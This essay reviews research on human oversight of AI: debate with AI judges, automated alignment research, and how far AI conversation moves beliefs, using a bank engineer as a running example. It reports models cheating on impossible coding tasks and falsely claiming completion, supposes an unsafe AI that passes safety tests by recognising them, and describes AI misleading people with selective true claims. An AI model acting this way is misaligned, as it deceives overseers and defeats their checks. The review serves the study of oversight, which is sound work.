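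Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, possibly by chance, and that of Gemma 3, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. Many of the facts were probably in the larger models' training data, so a debate could add little new information. Carro and colleagues also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), an experiment in which debate helped AI judges only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

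Larger panels of AI judges were not reliably more accurate than small ones, but in panels of seven, discussion helped when the judges were a mix of models and personalities. Carro and colleagues gave the judges true or false beliefs and let them discuss debates. When all seven were copies of one model, which view won depended on which had the majority, not on which was right. Judges in the minority gave up a right answer 17% of the time and a wrong one only 9% of the time. In mixed panels, minority judges gave up a right answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time.

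### Mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice

All these experiments use questions with known answers. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider work for which nobody has an answer key. One of them is Geoffrey Irving, who helped to invent debate. They examine the plan to have AI agents do the research that would show whether the next, more capable AI is safe. They assume the agents are not trying to sabotage the research.

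Much of this research consists of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and which people misjudge in systematic ways. One example is deciding how well a laboratory test of honesty predicts how an AI will behave after release.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that when an AI is trained on human approval, a larger share of its remaining mistakes are ones that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose an AI's reports contain 50 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and training removes 45 of the obvious ones. The reports improve from 60 errors to 15, but reviewers who notice only obvious errors now catch 33% of all errors, down from 83%. If they judge the AI by how rarely they find a mistake, they will trust it too much. The result in Wen and colleagues' experiment was worse than in this example, because people also became more likely to accept wrong answers to the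 same questions.

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They cite developers' tests from spring 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29% of the time. Anyone who knows that the task is impossible can spot the false report. Their argument is about later systems, which will do work that is harder to check, produce far more of it and make mistakes that don't resemble human ones.

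An overseer can also go wrong when every result she sees is correct. Suppose ten studies each test whether an AI is safe. A safe AI passes every test, and an unsafe one passes each test half the time. If she starts at 50% and treats the studies as independent, ten passes make her 99.9% confident that the AI is safe. But if there is a 10% chance that the AI can recognise tests, and an unsafe AI that recognises them would pass them all, she should be only 91% confident. The risk that the AI is unsafe is then about ninety times what she thought. Passing a thousand more tests of the same kind would barely change the 91% figure.

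Bowkis and colleagues give the similar example of ten papers that all rely on one theory of how AI models behave. Often nobody will know which assumptions a set of studies shares. AI agents with the same training may make the same mistakes, and so may their human reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues think that debate and similar methods have no satisfactory way to combine correlated, uncertain judgements. They propose experiments to measure how badly people combine such judgements, but report none.

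A serious objection to this pessimism is that scientists have made progress despite facing the same difficulties. Bowkis and colleagues discuss the aether, a medium that most 19th-century physicists believed light needed to travel, though they had no good evidence for it. Physicists gave up the idea because of Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Their judgement had been poor, but they corrected the error because they kept testing their theories. Hypotheses in psychology are harder to test, and Bowkis and colleagues think repeated research has corrected errors less effectively there.

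The comparison between the two fields suggests that agreement among reviewers is better evidence when tests could have proved them wrong, though two fields cannot show how often science fails to correct itself. Physicists could also be wrong about the aether for decades without causing much harm, whereas if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe, its developer may release it before anyone finds the mistake. Mistakes about weaker systems do less harm, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that methods that work on those systems may fail on systems more capable than people.

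The bank is better placed than either group of researchers because it can release the payment program to a few hundred accounts and check the balances every night. This would expose many of the engineer's mistakes at little cost. A small trial could still miss a fault that appears only in heavy use, such as the one that loses money when two payments reach the same account at once.

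## How far conversation with AI moves people's beliefs

The judges in the debate experiments had to find a right answer, but persuasion researchers usually measure only how far a message or conversation moves a person's opinion. Their results show how ordinary people compare with an ideal overseer. An ideal overseer's beliefs would not drift in a direction she could have predicted, and she would discount evidence that someone had picked for her. Nobody could persuade her of a claim and of its denial with equal ease, and she would know her own reasons for a verdict.

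### Whether people change their minds too much

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the martingale property into a test that works even when nobody knows what each piece of evidence was worth. They measure a person's uncertainty at credence *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty. They measure movement by squaring each change in credence and adding up the squares. When a credence goes from *p* to *q*,

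movement − fall in uncertainty = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

A Bayesian's expected value of *q* is *p*, so the right-hand side averages to zero. Over many changes of mind, her total movement should roughly equal the reduction in her uncertainty.

For example, someone watching two coin tosses starts 25% confident that both will land heads. If the first lands tails, her credence falls to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, her credence rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

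Now suppose the bank engineer's belief goes from 50% to 90%, 30%, 80%, 40% and finally 100% as reports about the payment program come in. Her movement is 1.29, about five times her initial uncertainty. That could be bad luck with one program, but if it happened with every program, she would be reacting too strongly to new reports or forgetting what she already knew.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who repeatedly updated their probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and those who updated too much on one event tended to do so on others. After removing rapid changes that looked like noise, Augenblick and Rabin found that prices for sports bets on the exchange Betfair moved about as much as uncertainty fell.

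An excess of 20% is fairly mild, but the test can miss steering. If a persuader moves the engineer from 50% to 75% every time, whatever the truth, her movement is 1/16 and her uncertainty also falls by 1/16, so she passes the test perfectly. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge this limitation. To detect steering, we have to know which way the persuader was pushing.

### Whether people allow for what they have not seen

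In *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), Benjamin Enke asked people to estimate the average of a set of numbers. They made a first guess, then saw more of the numbers, mainly ones that agreed with the guess. Suppose someone guesses high and sees 110, 130 and 150, while 50 and 70 stay hidden. The numbers she sees average 130, but all five average 102. Participants could have allowed for the hidden numbers, but a substantial fraction just averaged the ones they saw. For many, the hidden numbers apparently never came to mind. The mistake was more common when the problem was harder to compute.

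Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested Milgrom's argument that a persuader who stays silent reveals that he has something to hide. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), one player saw a secret number and could reveal it or say nothing. That player earned more when a second player guessed high, and the second player earned more for guessing accurately. The first players revealed high numbers and hid lower ones, which earned them more because many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence. This result came from guessers who did not get repeated feedback, so practice may help.

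Telling people about the persuader may also help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a general warning before an AI model tried to change their views. In one study, another group also learned what that particular model was trying to do. In earlier research, only labeling a message as AI-generated did not reduce its effect. This makes sense, because the label doesn't tell readers what the message left out.

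### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory and into one

Encouragingly, the best-known experiments on AI persuasion found that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more than in a control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. When the researchers contacted people from the first experiment again two months later, the effect had not faded significantly. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker judged 99.2% of the AI claims they checked to be true.

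*Science* later published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which warned readers that the researchers had applied the paper's screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and the data still show a reduction of about 20%. The point estimates above come from the original paper. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

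Part of such an effect could come from just thinking about the belief. An article republished by Brewminate describes people becoming less sure of conspiracy theories after reflecting on them, with or without a chatbot. But in the 2024 experiments, belief in the control groups fell by only 1% to 3%, so the AI's arguments seem to have caused most of the effect there.

These experiments alone cannot show whether people were responding to the truth, because the AI always argued against the theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, completed the contradiction test by also having the AI argue for theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

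| AI model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | When told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first row, people started at about 55 and ended near 69 or near 43, depending on which side the AI was randomly assigned to argue. A listener who knew the side was assigned would learn nothing from which side the AI took, so she should have moved only if its case was better or worse than she expected. The participants did not know this, which partly excuses how far they moved. They had also picked theories they were unsure about, so they were probably easier to move than people with firm views.

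The truth seemed to have some advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. GPT-5.2, which the researchers also tested, usually refused to promote the theories and often argued against them instead. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

The third row of the table helps show how far selective use of evidence can move beliefs. When GPT-4o had to be accurate, explicitly false claims fell from about 23% to 6% of its case for a theory, and its effect shrank by roughly two-thirds, partly because it ended up not arguing for the theory in 15% of conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect. A few false claims remained, so selective use of evidence may not explain all of that effect, but Costello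 and colleagues conclude that an AI can mislead people with true statements.

After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. This shows that people had not become attached to their new beliefs. However, an overseer may not have the same help, because here somebody knew which claims were false and told people at once.

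People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they were to publish it. When the AI argued against a theory, the proportion who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for one, the proportion rose by about 9 points, which could be due to chance. These were only mock posts, but an overseer puts her name to her verdict, and that may make her more cautious than her private opinion would suggest.

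### What makes AI persuasive, and how long it lasts

People may be almost as easy to move towards a falsehood as towards the truth because they respond to how much evidence they hear and can't tell how good it is. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They used AI and professional fact-checkers to count and rate the models' factual claims. Conversations with more checkable claims moved people further. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a percentage point on average.

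Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive combination of settings had an estimated effect of 15.9 percentage points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of making the models more persuasive, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A developer who rewards a system for convincing people could therefore make it less accurate, even without rewarding false claims.

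*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. AI still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Again, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

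How long the effects last varies a lot. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the effect of AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 to 0.4. The conspiracy theory experiments found no fading after two months. This may be because a person who learns why a specific claim is false has something definite to remember, while an opinion on a policy has many other influences. None of these experiments tested that explanation.

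A rapid fade is only partly reassuring, because the bank acts on the engineer's verdict when she gives it. By the time her confidence returns to its earlier level, the program may already be moving money. Waiting before she signs would weaken a misleading argument's effect on her, but it might weaken a sound argument's effect just as much.

### Whether people know what moved them

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only about a quarter of the switches. When they missed the switch, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by mentioning features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall called this "choice blindness".

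The effect extends beyond photographs. In a 2012 experiment by Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, people answered a survey on moral questions, and a trick page then reversed the meaning of two of their answers. About 69% accepted at least one reversed answer, and many argued for the opposite of what they had marked. Psychologists in Maastricht have found that some eyewitnesses also defend an identification they did not make.

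These were quick choices with little at stake, and some people may have noticed the trick and kept quiet. The engineer would probably notice if someone changed her verdict from "reject" to "approve", but she might miss a change in emphasis if the AI wrote up her reasons for her. She can protect herself by writing down her reasons before she reads the AI's summary.

The AI experiments give similar evidence about how well people notice what is influencing them. In their contests between people and AI, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' sense that the persuader had lied. People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. In the first of the two-sided conspiracy experiments, people rated the AI about equally unbiased whichever side it argued, and thought its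 arguments were better when it promoted the conspiracy theory.

### The case that people are hard to fool

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than such experiments suggest. If listening to others had usually left people worse off, he reasons, people would have evolved to stop listening, and communication would have broken down. People must therefore have ways of filtering what they hear, which psychologists call epistemic vigilance. They compare a claim with what they already believe, judge the reasons for it, and keep track of who is competent and who means well.

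Mercier argues that people tend to reject messages they lack good reason to trust, so they make more mistakes by ignoring good information than by accepting bad information. This would explain why propaganda and political campaigns so often fail. Many false beliefs that look like evidence of gullibility also have little effect on what people do. For example, someone may repeat a rumour that a shopkeeper is a criminal but keep shopping there. The small effect of pro-conspiracy arguments on what people would post fits this account fairly well.

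The strongest recent evidence for Mercier's view comes from a field experiment. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group's opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations after a single survey conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their views. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

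The hidden campaign had little effect, partly because the chatbot rarely raised the subject. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. But even among people who heard its arguments because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068, and people with more opportunities to hear them did not change their views more. The campaign also led people to rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and made them less willing to keep using it. Kalla and David Broockman had earlier reviewed 49 field experiments on contact by political campaigns and found minimal effects in general elections.

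These results are good news for elections but much less so for oversight. Most chatbot users never ask about basic income, but the engineer's job is to hear the AI's case for the program, so her situation is closer to the open conversation. Noticing an attempt at persuasion was evidently not enough to resist it. People in the open conversation were far more likely than people who had chatted about an unrelated topic to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it still moved them ten times as far as the hidden campaign did.

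Mercier's evolutionary argument also may not extend to AI. It gives a reason to think that vigilance works against the kinds of speakers people have long dealt with, who know a limited amount and need time to think. An AI in the 2026 contests made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the argument gives no reason to think that people can filter claims at that rate.

Another defence holds that many changes of mind are more rational than they look. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, in *Change My View*, start from the fact that two Bayesians can read the same evidence differently if they disagree about a background assumption. Suppose a program is 90% likely to be safe if its test suite is sound and 40% likely if it isn't. The engineer is 80% confident in the suite and a colleague is 40% confident. The gap between their credences that the program is safe is

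(0.9 − 0.4) × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.2.

If they settled their disagreement about the suite, they would also agree about the program. On this view, it can be rational to find someone more convincing after they establish common ground.

Freeborn and colleagues analysed 3,051 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds and mark the replies that succeed. Replies that conceded a point or showed empathy were more likely to change someone's mind, while direct challenges and evasions were less likely to. Replies that an AI model had labelled as using logic and evidence did slightly worse than others. This seems to conflict with the finding that factual claims persuade, but the study was observational, and people may turn to evidence when a discussion is already going badly. The researchers acknowledge that politeness, length or topic might explain the pattern. Even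 if concessions do help change minds, this offers an overseer little protection, because a persuader can concede a point whether or not its conclusion is true.

### From survey answers to a trained overseer

A change of opinion in a survey isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who hears twenty new facts about a housing policy probably should change her mind somewhat. The 2025 and 2026 policy experiments therefore show that AI can change people's opinions, but they don't show how often it does so in the wrong direction. The two-sided conspiracy experiments are better evidence of error, because most of the theories were false and people still moved towards believing them.

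Changing someone's opinion does not necessarily change their decision. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but that its effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. An engineer might have a higher opinion of a program after talking to the AI and still refuse to release it, or approve it without having become much more confident in it.

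Most participants were members of the public who spent about ten minutes on a subject they had no responsibility for, whereas the engineer has training, days to decide and the means to check claims. Suppose an AI makes 22 claims and six or seven are inaccurate, as in the most persuasive settings of 2025. If she properly checks three at random, she has about a two in three chance of finding a false one, and if she checks ten, the chance is about 99%. The participants had little opportunity to check claims. But checking would not show her what the AI had left out.

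Experience with AI may make people harder to persuade, but probably not enough by itself. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users and, to a small extent, more educated people were more resistant. Even in the least movable quarter of participants, the estimated difference between hearing the case for a theory and the case against it was 17.5 points. If an engineer needed to be 90% confident to approve a program and started at 80%, a shift of half that size would leave her about a point short.

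None of these experiments used professional reviewers judging work in their own field with their usual tools, so they can't show how far an AI could change such a reviewer's mind. The bank could test this by randomly splitting its engineers into two equal groups to review a program whose faults it already knows. One AI would argue to the first group that the program is safe, and another would argue to the second that it is not. All the engineers could run any tests they liked. If 70% of the first group and 30% of the second approved the program, the choice of AI would have decided the verdict of about four engineers in ten.
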